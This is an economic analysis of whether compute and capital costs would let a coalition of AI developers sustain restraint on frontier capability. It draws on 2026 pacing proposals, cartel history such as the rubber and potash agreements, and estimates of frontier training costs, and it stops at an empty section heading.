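# Compute and capital costs as barriers to entry when AI developers restrain themselves

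## The argument and its terms

Building an AI model as capable as the best existing ones takes billions of dollars and tens of thousands of specialised chips. Economists call such requirements barriers to entry, meaning costs or obstacles that keep newcomers from competing with established producers. If several AI developers agreed to slow down and another stayed outside the agreement, the outsider could keep improving its models and overtake them. The members would then have given up their lead, and the capability that worried them would exist anyway, perhaps later and under the control of a less careful developer. Agreements to limit the supply of oil, coffee or tin have often failed in roughly this way, because producers outside the agreement increased their output. Some writers expect a different outcome in AI, because few outsiders could afford to catch up and those few would need a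 long time.

The question became practical in 2026. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier" (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for slowing down later, but did not ask for a pause. They said that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). On 12 September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and called for slower progress now. He proposed outside evaluators working inside each company, limits that companies in democratic countries would set together, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Others replied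 that rivals would not stop. President Trump insisted that the United States keep its lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, *AI slow down*, 2026). Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, thought a slowdown possible in theory but called the cooperation it would need "highly unrealistic" (The Times of Israel, *The problem with slowing down AI*).

### Models, compute and chips

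The AI models discussed here are very large sets of numbers, called parameters, that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers set the parameters through training, in which a program processes enormous amounts of text and other data and adjusts the numbers little by little to improve the outputs. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train a model. Developers have made better models in large part by using more training compute, and *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) locates the really significant barrier to entry in this effort to build larger and more capable models.

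An AI chip is a processor that performs huge numbers of these operations at once. Most are GPUs, a type first designed for computer graphics. Frontier developers link these chips together in data centres, and in 2026 their clusters typically contain 100,000 GPUs. A cluster of that size costs three to five billion dollars, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), and draws about 130 to 180 megawatts from the grid.

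The frontier is the highest level of AI capability that any developer has reached at a given time. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett take a frontier model to be one that comes close to or exceeds the average capability of the most capable existing models and differs from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. A workable limit on it would therefore probably have to apply to something countable, such as training compute.

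An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* explains that most of the leading Chinese companies release their best models this way. Alaga and Schuett point out that a developer can restrict access if it finds a danger in a model on its own servers, but not once the weights are public.

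### Inside and outside the agreement

Restraint is a pause, slowdown or cap on AI capability that developers accept by pledge, agreement or law. Alaga and Schuett describe versions of a pause that range from voluntary action under public pressure, through contracts between developers or with a shared auditor, to a legal duty. In a follow-up essay of November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He instead proposes milder legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems improving themselves. Delaying the release of a finished model falls outside restraint in the strict sense because, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes, it doesn't slow the growth of capability inside the company.

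The coalition consists of the developers or states that have accepted the restraint. It could be two or three companies in California, or the United States and China with every developer under their jurisdiction. Governments can enlarge it quickly. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that Washington could already require US companies to slow frontier development, with little setup time. The outside fringe is every developer, active or new, that the restraint does not bind. A holdout is a member of the fringe that is already at or near the frontier.

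### The argument in six steps

1. Outsiders undo restraint only if they can expand.
2. Reaching the frontier takes very large capital.
3. It also takes advanced chips, which few firms make and few own.
4. So the outside fringe is smaller than in commodity markets.
5. It is also slower.
6. So restraint among a few developers can last longer than a commodity agreement.

Published work supports parts of this argument. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) found that the cost of frontier training runs was growing 2.4-fold a year, which would put the largest above one billion dollars by 2027 if the trend continued. It concluded that only a few large companies and government institutions can operate at that level, and that their small number could make coordination easier. The essay *America First* goes further, suggesting that US companies could slow the frontier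 by coordinating only among themselves and still keep their lead, though it labels this speculation. ChinaTalk, after a longer look at the numbers, also finds a US slowdown more compatible with a continued US lead than many people think.

The opening premise depends heavily on what "expand" means. In a commodity market, total output matters, so a thousand growers who each plant a little more can together push the price down. AI capability doesn't add up in this way. A cap at the frontier still holds if a thousand developers are two years behind it, but one developer who exceeds it can be enough to defeat its purpose. Alaga and Schuett make the same point about voluntary pauses, where a single developer who doesn't take part might be enough to cause severe harm.

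Outsiders can also break a coalition before they catch up with it, because members who see a competitor closing in may leave early. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* describes how, each week that a company holds back, rivals can release better models and win over its customers, investors and researchers. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, put the US lead over China at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". For someone who reasons like that, seeing a rival get closer is already a reason to quit. The barrier therefore has to keep outsiders far enough behind that members don't feel pressed to leave.

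There is a strong case that the chip supply is concentrated. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that several critical steps in the supply chain, including design and production, have fewer than three suppliers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares this with nuclear technology. The sensitive goods on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three companies. Part of this barrier depends on policy, though. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that Amodei wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment away from China. This would deliberately raise the barrier to give the democracies room to slow down, but a later government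 could lower it again.

The size of the fringe depends on where one draws the line. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* counts tens of organisations at the frontier. The 2025 comparison with nuclear technology describes governance as concentrating on five to ten companies, and Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, sees just two American firms dominating progress at the frontier. The lower counts support the argument only if the developers they exclude cannot reach the top. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* anticipated a market with very few leaders and intense competition behind them, and having many developers just behind the leaders would do little to protect restraint. The comparison with commodity markets also depends on the record of the commodity agreements themselves.

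The conclusion is only that restraint "can last longer", with no number of years given, and it rests on the assumption that members keep their word. Whatever outsiders do, a coalition could still fail because members cheat or disagree over when to resume. But temporary restraint could still be worthwhile. Amodei thinks that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent it on safety research.

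Some critics also accept that the industry is concentrated but object to the consequences. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* predicts that pacing would enrich incumbents and crush newcomers under rules that only established firms can afford to meet. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objects to a few powerful companies from one country setting the limits for everybody. Neither objection shows that restraint would collapse, and if the rules did burden newcomers that heavily, restraint might last longer in the countries that enforced them.

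### Few, small and late

People who argue that the cost of AI protects developers who restrain themselves tend to conflate three claims: that few can enter, that entrants stay small, and that entrants arrive late. One of these can be true when another is false. A rich government might be one of very few possible entrants and still build on a huge scale. A university group that modifies an open-weight model stays small, but it is one of thousands. A well-funded company might spend enough to reach the frontier within a year, and it would then be neither small nor late.

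Having few potential entrants mainly helps a coalition of self-restrained developers with diplomacy. If only five or six outsiders could ever reach the frontier, the coalition knows whom to persuade, pay or regulate. If an entrant is small, it can serve fewer customers and run fewer copies of its model, which eases the commercial pressure on coalition members. An entrant's small size gives much less protection against a dangerous capability, since even a modest developer with the right model can release the weights to everybody.

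How long restraint can hold depends on how late outsiders are, and if the claim about lateness is false, the conclusion fails even if the other two claims are true. Two measures of lateness are easy to confuse. A follower's lag is the time between the frontier reaching a level of capability and the follower reaching it. Catch-up time is how long an outsider needs to reach a frontier that has stopped moving. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, according to an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that ChinaTalk cites. That figure is a lag measured while both sides were moving, so it doesn't imply that Chinese developers would draw level seven months into an American pause. They might take longer if much of their progress came from learning from each new American model, or less time if their own spending were rising fast.

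### New entrants and holdouts

A new entrant must raise the money, obtain the chips and hire the researchers before it can train anything at the frontier. A holdout has already done all of that, so barriers to entry would not slow it even if the premises about capital and chips were entirely true. High barriers may even help it by keeping out newcomers that would compete for the customers the coalition gives up. 80,000 Hours reckons that if OpenAI paused for a month today, its competitors would get about a month ahead, and a competitor whose AI systems could do all the work of AI research might gain several months in that time.

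Persuasion or law can get a holdout to join. Alaga and Schuett suspect that developers might accept a pause only if their main competitors also take part, so one leading developer's refusal can lead others to refuse too. Amodei favours regulating all US frontier companies because regulation would also reach those that won't cooperate voluntarily. However, American law does not bind a developer in Hangzhou or Beijing.

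Chinese developers are hard to classify under this distinction. They have trained strong models and trail the leading US companies by months, which makes them look like holdouts in any American agreement. But the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the leading US companies have access to roughly 16 times as much AI compute, a figure ChinaTalk relies on. The barrier did not keep Chinese developers out of the field, but scarce chips may still limit how fast they can expand. A forecast about a US-only coalition therefore depends largely on their chip supply, and much less on the cost of starting a company from nothing.

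The claim that high costs keep new developers out faces three main objections. First, the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls as chips and methods improve, so a model that only the largest developers can afford today may be affordable for many others a few years later. Second, outsiders can avoid much of the expense by using the leaders' published weights, stealing their secrets or training on their models' outputs. Third, governments can fund entrants that no private investor would.

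## How outside producers undo output cuts in commodity markets

The argument's first step, that outsiders undo restraint only if they can expand, comes from the study of cartels, groups of producers that agree to limit sales or fix prices. Outsiders profit from the higher price its members create, and the harm they do to the cartel depends on how much output they can add and how soon.

### A dominant group and its fringe

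Economists usually start with a model in which one large firm sets the price and a competitive fringe of many producers, each too small to influence that price, sells as much as is profitable. Whitney's *Economics 250*, a set of college course notes, applies the same model to a cartel, whose members together take the place of the large firm.

Outsiders supply part of what buyers want at the price the members choose. The members are left with residual demand, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *The "Dominant Firm" and a Competitive Fringe* shows as total demand minus the supply of these outsiders, the fringe. The members choose the price that earns them the most from this residual demand.

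Suppose buyers want 100 − P units at price P and each unit costs the members 20 to produce. Outsiders supply k(P − 20) units, where k measures how readily they can expand as the price rises above 20. If everybody competed, the price would fall to 20 and total output would be 80. If the members set the price as a group, they sell the remaining 100 − P − k(P − 20) units and earn a margin of m = P − 20 on each. Their profit is m × (80 − (1 + k)m), which is highest when m = 40/(1 + k).

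| k | Price | Members' output | Outsiders' output | Total output | Fall from 80 | Members' profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 1,600 |
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 800 |
| 3 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 70 | 10 | 400 |

The members cut their output by 40 units in all three cases. Outsiders replace none of that cut when k is 0, half of it when k is 1, and three quarters when k is 3. If k were 1 and the members insisted on a price of 60, ignoring the outsiders, the outsiders would supply all 40 units that buyers wanted at that price, and the members would sell nothing.

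In this model, a barrier to entry is anything that keeps k low. The model leaves out time, but in practice k grows as time passes. In the first months outsiders can only work their existing farms and mines harder, but later they can open new ones. A cartel might therefore start with a price near 60 that falls towards 30 as new capacity comes into use. Inefficient outsiders can also produce. Whitney describes a "price umbrella", under which the dominant group tolerates high-cost producers that it could undercut.

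### What the cartel record shows

*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviews a wide range of studies of real cartels and puts their average life at about five years. The averages in the large samples range from 3.7 to 10 years, and the highest comes from legal Japanese export cartels that the state actively supported.

Five years is a poor forecast for any single agreement, though, because the distribution has two peaks. Among 42 international cartels that American or European authorities prosecuted in the 1990s, a large group lasted only one year, about twice as many lasted four to six, and a few lasted much longer. In a separate set of case studies covering 19 industries, the median was six years but the mean was fourteen. None of these samples is random, since prosecutors chose some of the cases and historians chose others because the records were good or the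 story was interesting. Levenstein and Suslow also left out state-run cartels such as OPEC, whose aims go beyond profit, so their averages are a loose guide to restraint that governments impose.

In the individual case studies, entry by outsiders was the main cause of just over a third of cartel breakdowns. Bargaining problems among members caused about a quarter, and cheating less than a tenth. The larger samples seem to differ, with cheating and disagreement ending between 24 and 59 percent of cartels, and entry or substitute products between 16 and 41 percent. Part of the difference arises because the larger samples count cheating and disagreement together. In both sets of studies, entry is one of the biggest threats, but trouble among members is at least roughly as common. Many of these cartels would have collapsed even if outsiders had been unable to enter.

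The two threats also change differently over time. Members sometimes get better at bargaining with experience, but entry becomes more likely the longer outsiders have to respond to the high price. One estimate in the review is that a cartel in its tenth year is 28 to 48 percent more likely to dissolve than one in its fifth.

There is fairly good evidence that cartels fail when barriers to entry are low. American salt producers tried to fix prices for much of the nineteenth century, and each attempt collapsed within a year or two. Levenstein attributes this to how easy it was to start making salt. Attempts to control distilled alcohol failed for the same reason. Three statistical studies also found that cartels last longer when their members control more of the market, as the model predicts, because a larger share for the cartel leaves a smaller fringe of outside producers.

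The evidence is more mixed where barriers to entry are high. A study of British industries found collusion more likely where production needed more capital, and American export associations tended to form where entry was slow. But an older comparison of convicted firms with a random sample found fewer colluders in industries with high barriers. That result may have more to do with who gets caught, or with some industries having so few firms that they can keep prices up without a formal agreement.

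The British study also found that investment in fixed capital went together with more collusion, while heavy sunk costs in research and advertising went together with less. Frontier AI developers have both kinds of cost. A data centre full of chips is fixed capital, but researchers' salaries and the experiments behind a new model are much more like research spending. It isn't clear which finding should apply to AI, and the argument from capital costs usually relies only on the favourable one, about fixed capital. The study also found collusion less likely in rapidly growing markets, where growth adds uncertainty and invites entry, and the AI market is growing rapidly.

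Cartels have also created their own barriers to entry. Potash producers obtained export tariffs, and makers of citric acid sought protection against cheap imports. Shipping cartels fought newcomers with price wars. In a study of 47 attempts to enter their routes, a typical price war lasted three months and halved the price at the ports the entrant served. The export controls that Amodei wants on chips would protect an AI coalition from outside competitors in roughly the way tariffs protected potash producers.

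### Rubber under the Stevenson scheme

Natural rubber in the 1920s is the clearest case of producers restraining output while a large group of others stayed outside the agreement. Prices had collapsed after the First World War, and British interests controlled about three quarters of world production. From November 1922, the British colonies of Malaya and Ceylon limited exports under the Stevenson scheme. *A survey of the trade in rubber manufactured goods*, written soon after the scheme ended, describes how each estate received a standard quota based on its productive capacity. Exports began at 60 percent of this standard, and duties made it pointless to export more. The planners aimed for a London price of 15 pence a pound, enough for a moderate profit.

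The Dutch refused to take part. Some British-owned estates in the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, followed the rules voluntarily, but they produced only 25 to 30 percent of that colony's rubber. The colony's other producers could sell as much as they liked at a price that British restraint was holding up.

For a time, the scheme pushed the price of rubber far above its target. The quota had fallen to 50 percent by the end of 1924, just before a new low-pressure tyre that needed about two pounds more rubber became popular. According to *A survey of the trade in rubber manufactured goods*, the price rose from 18 pence in January 1925 to 56 pence in June, nearly four times the planners' target. Leo Amery, the British colonial secretary, told Parliament that July that the Dutch East Indies' producing area and output had grown, especially among native growers, while British net exports in 1924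 had been below those of 1922 (Hansard, 1925). In another answer, recorded in Hansard under *rubber output restriction*, he conceded that stable prices "must obviously benefit all producers who are not subject to restriction", but he saw no reason to expect lasting harm to British interests.

Most of the native growers were smallholders, and entry cost them very little. Purwanto, in *The Economy of Indonesian Smallholder Rubber, 1890s-1940*, reports that in 1926 a thousand seeds of one kind cost 25 Dutch cents, and that families did most of the early work themselves while also growing rice and coffee. Local officials tried, with little success, to stop people from planting more rubber and to interest them in food crops. Exports from Jambi, a district of Sumatra, rose from 4,300 tons in 1919 to more than 20,000 tons in 1929.

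Money didn't keep outside growers from entering the market, but time should have, because a rubber tree is ready for tapping only in its fifth or sixth year. *A survey of the trade in rubber manufactured goods* dates the great wave of native planting to 1925, 1926 and 1927, so those trees gave their first rubber in about 1930 or later, after the scheme had ended. The same survey found practically no new planting between 1920 and 1922, and only a little in 1923. Nearly all the outside rubber sold during the scheme must therefore have come from trees planted before 1920, which is why the delay didn't protect the British producers. The growers who owned those trees were closer to what this report calls holdouts than to new entrants. Anyone who forecast the life of the scheme from the time it takes to build from nothing would have been badly wrong.

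Britain lifted the restrictions in November 1928, after six years. Outside growers were only part of the reason the restrictions failed. American tyre makers had bought heavily when prices were at their peak, and when they stopped buying and used up their stocks in 1926, the price dropped to 21 pence by June. American consumers were urging each other to save rubber. The historian Silvano Wueschner describes how Herbert Hoover, then US commerce secretary, supported new sources of rubber under American control. One of the studies in Levenstein and Suslow's review lists rubber among four cartels that technological change ended. The rubber case fits the model's prediction about outsiders, but we can't tell from it how much of the failure they caused by themselves.

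In 1934 the main producing countries tried again, this time with the Dutch included, and the new agreement covered at least 90 percent of world production. It lasted until early 1942, when the war in the Pacific reached the plantations. Rubber trees took as long to grow as before, but far fewer producers were outside the agreement. Purwanto found that the ban on new planting and the export limits nearly stopped the smallholders' expansion, although he thinks their own loss of interest mattered more than enforcement. Even so, the British position did not recover. *The evolving political economy of Malaya's rubber development* reports that restrictions on planting left Malaya's rubber area almost unchanged, and that by 1941 the Dutch East Indies produced more than Malaya. A leader that restrains itself can lose its lead permanently, even if most other producers later accept restraints too.

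### When entry is expensive

Tin and coffee agreements were mostly short. Levenstein and Suslow list three tin agreements, which started in 1929, 1931 and 1935 and lasted two, three and two years, and three coffee agreements in the late 1950s, none of which lasted more than three years. After OPEC raised the price of oil in the 1970s, producers in the North Sea, Alaska and Mexico expanded and took a large part of OPEC's market.

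Cartels in potash, a mineral used as fertiliser, lasted much longer. Unlike a new crop grower, a new potash producer has to find a deposit and dig a mine before it can sell anything. Levenstein and Suslow count eight potash cartels from 1877 onwards, which lasted 9.4 years on average and 20 years at most. In 1910 the price of potash was double the average cost.

New producers entered the potash industry despite the cost of a mine, and the cartels had anywhere between 3 and 30 members. The cartels survived largely by admitting the newcomers. Large buyers also tried to get around the cartel by producing potash themselves and by tempting members to cheat, and American fertiliser makers organised a national merger partly to weaken it. High capital costs seem to have limited entrants to a number that the cartel could absorb, which would have been much harder with forty thousand rubber smallholders.

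The De Beers diamond cartel is the most favourable case. It lasted a hundred years before its first breakdown, and the largest firm's market share fell only from almost 100 percent in 1880 to 80 percent in 1994. In American sugar refining, by contrast, the leading firm's share fell from 92 percent in 1892 to 25 percent in 1927. A South African cement cartel lasted 40 years. Its three firms controlled 95 percent of the market and charged just 10 percent above the world price, which left outsiders with little to gain. But De Beers was also South African, and two cases from one country are weak evidence for a general rule about industries that are expensive to enter. Levenstein and Suslow suspect that the country's particular institutions may have helped both cartels.

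In commodity markets, restraint tends to be short-lived when anyone can enter cheaply, unless the agreement covers nearly everyone. It can last for decades where entry is expensive, often because members bring the few new producers into the agreement, but that approach is much less useful for AI.

### The total and the maximum

A commodity cartel has to limit total output, whereas a cap on AI capability only has to limit how capable any single model is. In 1936 Jambi had 43,189 rubber smallholders, with about 1,700 trees each on average, and all of their rubber added to world supply. Forty thousand developers who each train a small model don't together produce a frontier model. This difference is the strongest reason to think that the history of commodities is too pessimistic a guide to AI.

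The advantage disappears once any developer passes the cap. In an invented example with ten outsiders, one strong developer has a 50 percent chance of passing the cap within some period, and nine weak ones have a 2 percent chance each. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 58 percent. If rising costs then drive out all nine weak developers, the probability falls only to 50 percent. In a commodity market, removing nine producers out of ten might remove most of the outside supply, particularly if they were of similar size. Here it helps little, because the barrier removes the developers who were least likely to pass the cap. If all ten outsiders were equally strong, a barrier that excluded most of them would help a lot. But costs generally exclude the weakest first, so counting the developers a barrier keeps out will tend to exaggerate the protection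 it gives.

Restraint in commodity markets usually weakens gradually, and half the restraint has roughly half the value. With k at 3 in the earlier example, outsiders replace three quarters of the cut, but the members still get a price of 30, well above their cost of 20. A capability cap, by contrast, can hold completely for two years and then fail in a week. Those two years may still have been valuable, but after it fails the cap no longer keeps the dangerous capability out of the world.

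The coalition also can't easily repair the damage by admitting the newcomer, as the potash producers did. A new mine that joined a cartel could accept a quota and dig less the following year. A developer that has passed the cap can agree to go no further, but it already has the model, and if it has published the weights, everyone else has the model too. An AI coalition would need to bring in the strongest outsiders before they reached the cap, when they had little to bargain with and perhaps little reason to join.

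Outsiders' total output still matters because it adds to the commercial pressure on members to leave the agreement. Many small outsiders can together take a good share of the market for ordinary uses that don't need a frontier model, such as customer service or routine programming. A member that leaves becomes about the most capable outsider there could be.

### Who pays for the expansion

When a commodity cartel raises prices by cutting output, it also raises the income of outside producers, who can use the money to expand. When British quotas helped push rubber from 18 to 56 pence, outside growers received the new price on every pound they sold, whether they had two hundred trees or ten thousand. The more firmly the members held back, the more money outsiders had for planting. The question for AI is whether a cap on capability would also help fund the growth of outside developers.

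A cap on training does not raise prices as directly as a cut in commodity output does, because access to existing models does not become scarce. Companies can go on selling it to as many customers as their data centres can serve. The price may well fall, since a developer that has stopped paying for ever larger training runs can afford to charge less. An outsider with a slightly worse model than the coalition's would therefore get no help from raised prices. The case would be closer to that of rubber if the restraint also limited the chips available for serving customers, because buyers would then compete for a fixed supply and some would turn to outsiders.

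A cap creates unmet demand for models that exceed it. Some customers would pay a great deal for such a model, and while the restraint holds, no member can sell them one. The first outsider to exceed the cap would have all of these customers to itself. An outsider would therefore earn little or nothing until it passed the cap, whereas in rubber even the smallest grower was paid for every pound. That should discourage cautious investors and small companies, but it could encourage a rich developer that is already near the frontier and knows exactly how much further it has to go.

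Restraint could also make chips and researchers cheaper or easier for outsiders to get, if the leading developers bought fewer chips and hired fewer researchers. A cap that stopped the frontier from advancing would also make an outsider's investment safer. A follower normally spends heavily on a model that looks out of date within months. Under a cap, the same model would stay competitive for longer and have more time to earn back its cost. I expect this effect to be larger than the effect on chip prices, at least if coalition members kept buying chips to serve their customers, but there is no historical case from which to measure either effect.

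Whether outsiders enter also depends on how long they expect the restraint to last. Sumatran growers who planted in 1926 were betting on the price in the 1930s, but seeds were so cheap that they could risk being wrong. Someone who has to spend billions of dollars on a data centre needs a better idea of what will happen. If the coalition announces a six-month pause, an outsider starting from nothing has almost no hope of profiting from it and so will probably not start. A cap with no end date gives the same outsider a reason to begin building. The cost barrier is therefore likely to protect short restraint better than long restraint, even aside from the extra time that long restraint gives outsiders.

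Unlike rubber producers, the coalition could also start a price war to drive out a newcomer without giving up its own restraint. A commodity cartel has to abandon its restraint during a price war, because low prices mean selling more, but AI developers could sharply cut the price of their existing models while keeping the cap in place. That might ruin a start-up that depends on revenue, although competition authorities could object, and it would do much less to an entrant with other sources of money. Governments have financed memory-chip makers through years of losses for reasons of national strategy, and an AI developer with that kind of backing would not need revenue from the coalition's customers to expand.

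## What it costs to build a frontier model

An outsider that wants to exceed a cap on AI capability must first pay for a model about as good as the coalition's best, and the argument's second premise is that this takes a very large amount of capital. Published cost figures range from tens of millions of dollars to tens of billions, largely because some cover a single training run while others cover the chips it runs on or a whole year of research.

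### Costing a training run

To estimate the cost of a run, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, work out how many hours of chip time its operations take and multiply by an hourly price:

cost = training compute ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the number of operations per second a chip can perform under ideal conditions, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the run achieves. It stays well below one, partly because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and each other.

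Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, and lists it as the largest known training run. If xAI used only Nvidia H100 chips, which have a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, and achieved 35 percent utilisation, each chip would have performed about 1.25 × 10¹⁸ useful operations an hour. The run would then have taken about 400 million chip-hours and cost about $800 million at two dollars per chip-hour.

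The estimated cost depends heavily on the assumed utilisation and chip price. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent utilisation for the main phase of training and $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, which puts the cost of the same run between $600 million and $2.8 billion. A separate Epoch AI estimate, based on what is known about Grok 3, gives 246 million H100-hours and $490 million for Grok 4. That is also about two dollars an hour, but combined with the FLOP figure it implies 57 percent utilisation, which seems high. Denain and Wu chose low values because they were studying Chinese developers, whose H800 chips match the H100's peak speed but move data more slowly. xAI may also have done some of the work in less precise arithmetic, which chips perform faster. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* notes that the company did not disclose its training methods, so outsiders can't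 check. A reasonable guess is between $500 million and $1 billion.

### How fast the cost has grown

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* estimates that training costs grew 2.4-fold a year (90 percent confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9), based on 41 models released up to the end of 2023 that each ranked in the top ten for training compute at the time. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, gives a faster rate of 3.5-fold a year, though another Epoch AI page still shows the older figure.

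The faster rate fits Epoch's other trends. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year since 2023. At those rates, spending has to grow about 3.4-fold a year (5 ÷ 1.49).

The two rates soon lead to very different forecasts. The 2024 study put the cost of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at $40 million. From that starting point, 2.4-fold annual growth gives the study's forecast of about $1 billion for the start of 2027, while 3.5-fold growth gives $4.7 billion. The $490 million estimate for Grok 4 falls between the roughly $310 million and $740 million that the two rates give for July 2025. It may not be strictly comparable with the GPT-4 figure, though, because estimates depend on the method used. In the 2024 study, cloud rental prices gave costs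 about twice as high as the preferred approach. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) also acknowledges limited data on closed models after early 2025, so both rates are uncertain for the most recent models.

### Before the final run

The $40 million figure for GPT-4 covers only electricity and the chips' depreciation during the final training run. Buying those chips and the equipment around them cost about $800 million, twenty times as much. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* recommends using the purchase price as a guide to capital barriers, because a developer that owns its hardware needs the full sum before training starts.

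The gap is probably similar for Grok 4. Ukrainska Pravda's *Training the Grok 4 AI cost $490 million* reports that Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, had more than 200,000 GPUs. A cluster of that size could supply 246 million chip-hours in about seven weeks. It would cost $6 to $10 billion, based on the figure of $3 to $5 billion per 100,000 GPUs in *Sovereign by necessity?*

Most of the computing that goes into a model happens outside the final training run. Developers try out ideas at small scale, generate artificial training data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu compared OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

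| Developer | Spending period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The estimates for the Chinese companies match each spending period with the models released one quarter later, since developers pay for research months before a release. All three shares have wide error bars. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which might have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 6.4 to 23.5 percent. That is probably too low, because the calculation removes the cost of training these models but not the cost of the research behind them. Experiments also tend to use chips less efficiently than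 final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending.

Even so, these companies spent roughly four to ten times as much on R&D compute as on final runs. The 2024 study assumed only 1.2 to 4 times for the models it examined, but it counted the development of one model at a time, while a year's research budget also supports later models and abandoned ideas. Applied to the $490 million estimate for Grok 4, the newer ratios would give $2.2 to $5.1 billion, before salaries. For GPT-4 and three other models, the 2024 study estimated that research staff made up 29 to 49 percent of development costs, including the shares they received.

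An entrant may not have to repeat all of this research. Denain and Wu reason that a follower can learn from the leaders which ideas work, skip many experiments and spend more of its budget on actual training. MiniMax's higher share fits that prediction but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent no more than about 4 percent of what OpenAI did. That was enough to build models behind the frontier, but we can't infer from it how much closing the remaining gap would cost.

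### What the leading developers spend now

Budgets have grown sharply since 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. In 2025, about half of its compute went to research and training and the rest to serving customers. At the same split, its R&D compute would cost about $25 billion in 2026.

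Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. It estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. Anthropic then spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, the year it released its first Claude models.

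The range among the leaders is narrower when measured in chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s and xAI about 615,000, with Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta's AI division in between. The estimates for Google and Meta are especially rough because Epoch AI had to guess how those companies divide their chips between frontier AI and other uses.

An outsider could exceed a cap on a smaller budget than these, because it would not need the chips that serve hundreds of millions of users or research on models far beyond the cap. But it would probably lose money for years. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax had expenses of $314 million on revenue of $53 million in the first three quarters of 2025, and that Z.ai had expenses of $312 million on revenue of $27 million in the first half of that year.

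### Is a large bill a barrier?

Economists disagree about whether a high cost counts as a barrier to entry when every firm in the industry has to pay it. In 1956, Joe Bain defined a barrier as an advantage of established sellers over potential entrants, reflected in how far the sellers can keep prices above the competitive level without attracting newcomers. In 1968, George Stigler used a narrower definition that counted only costs that entrants must bear and established firms do not.

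Some evidence points to a barrier in Bain's sense. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026, up from 12 cents a year earlier. Lasting high margins would suggest that the company is protected from newcomers. But these margins are recent, and Anthropic has to fund its research from them. Anthropic has also lacked the chips to meet demand, and such a shortage can keep prices up for a while even in an industry that is easy to enter.

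Stigler's test mostly excludes the training bill, because OpenAI and a start-up would both have to pay for the same run. It counts only costs that are higher for the start-up, such as borrowing on worse terms. But the economists McAfee, Mialon and Williams, who compared the competing definitions, pointed out that the test is ambiguous about costs that incumbents paid in the past. This ambiguity becomes important under a cap, because every developer at the cap has already paid to get there and the entrant has not.

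McAfee, Mialon and Williams also define an antitrust barrier as a cost that delays entry and so leaves society worse off than if equally costly entry had happened at once. A coalition would reject the claim about harm, since it thinks delay is good for society. But the case for durable restraint does need costs that delay entry, and a newcomer can lose a great deal of time raising money that its rivals already have.

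### What an entrant can get back

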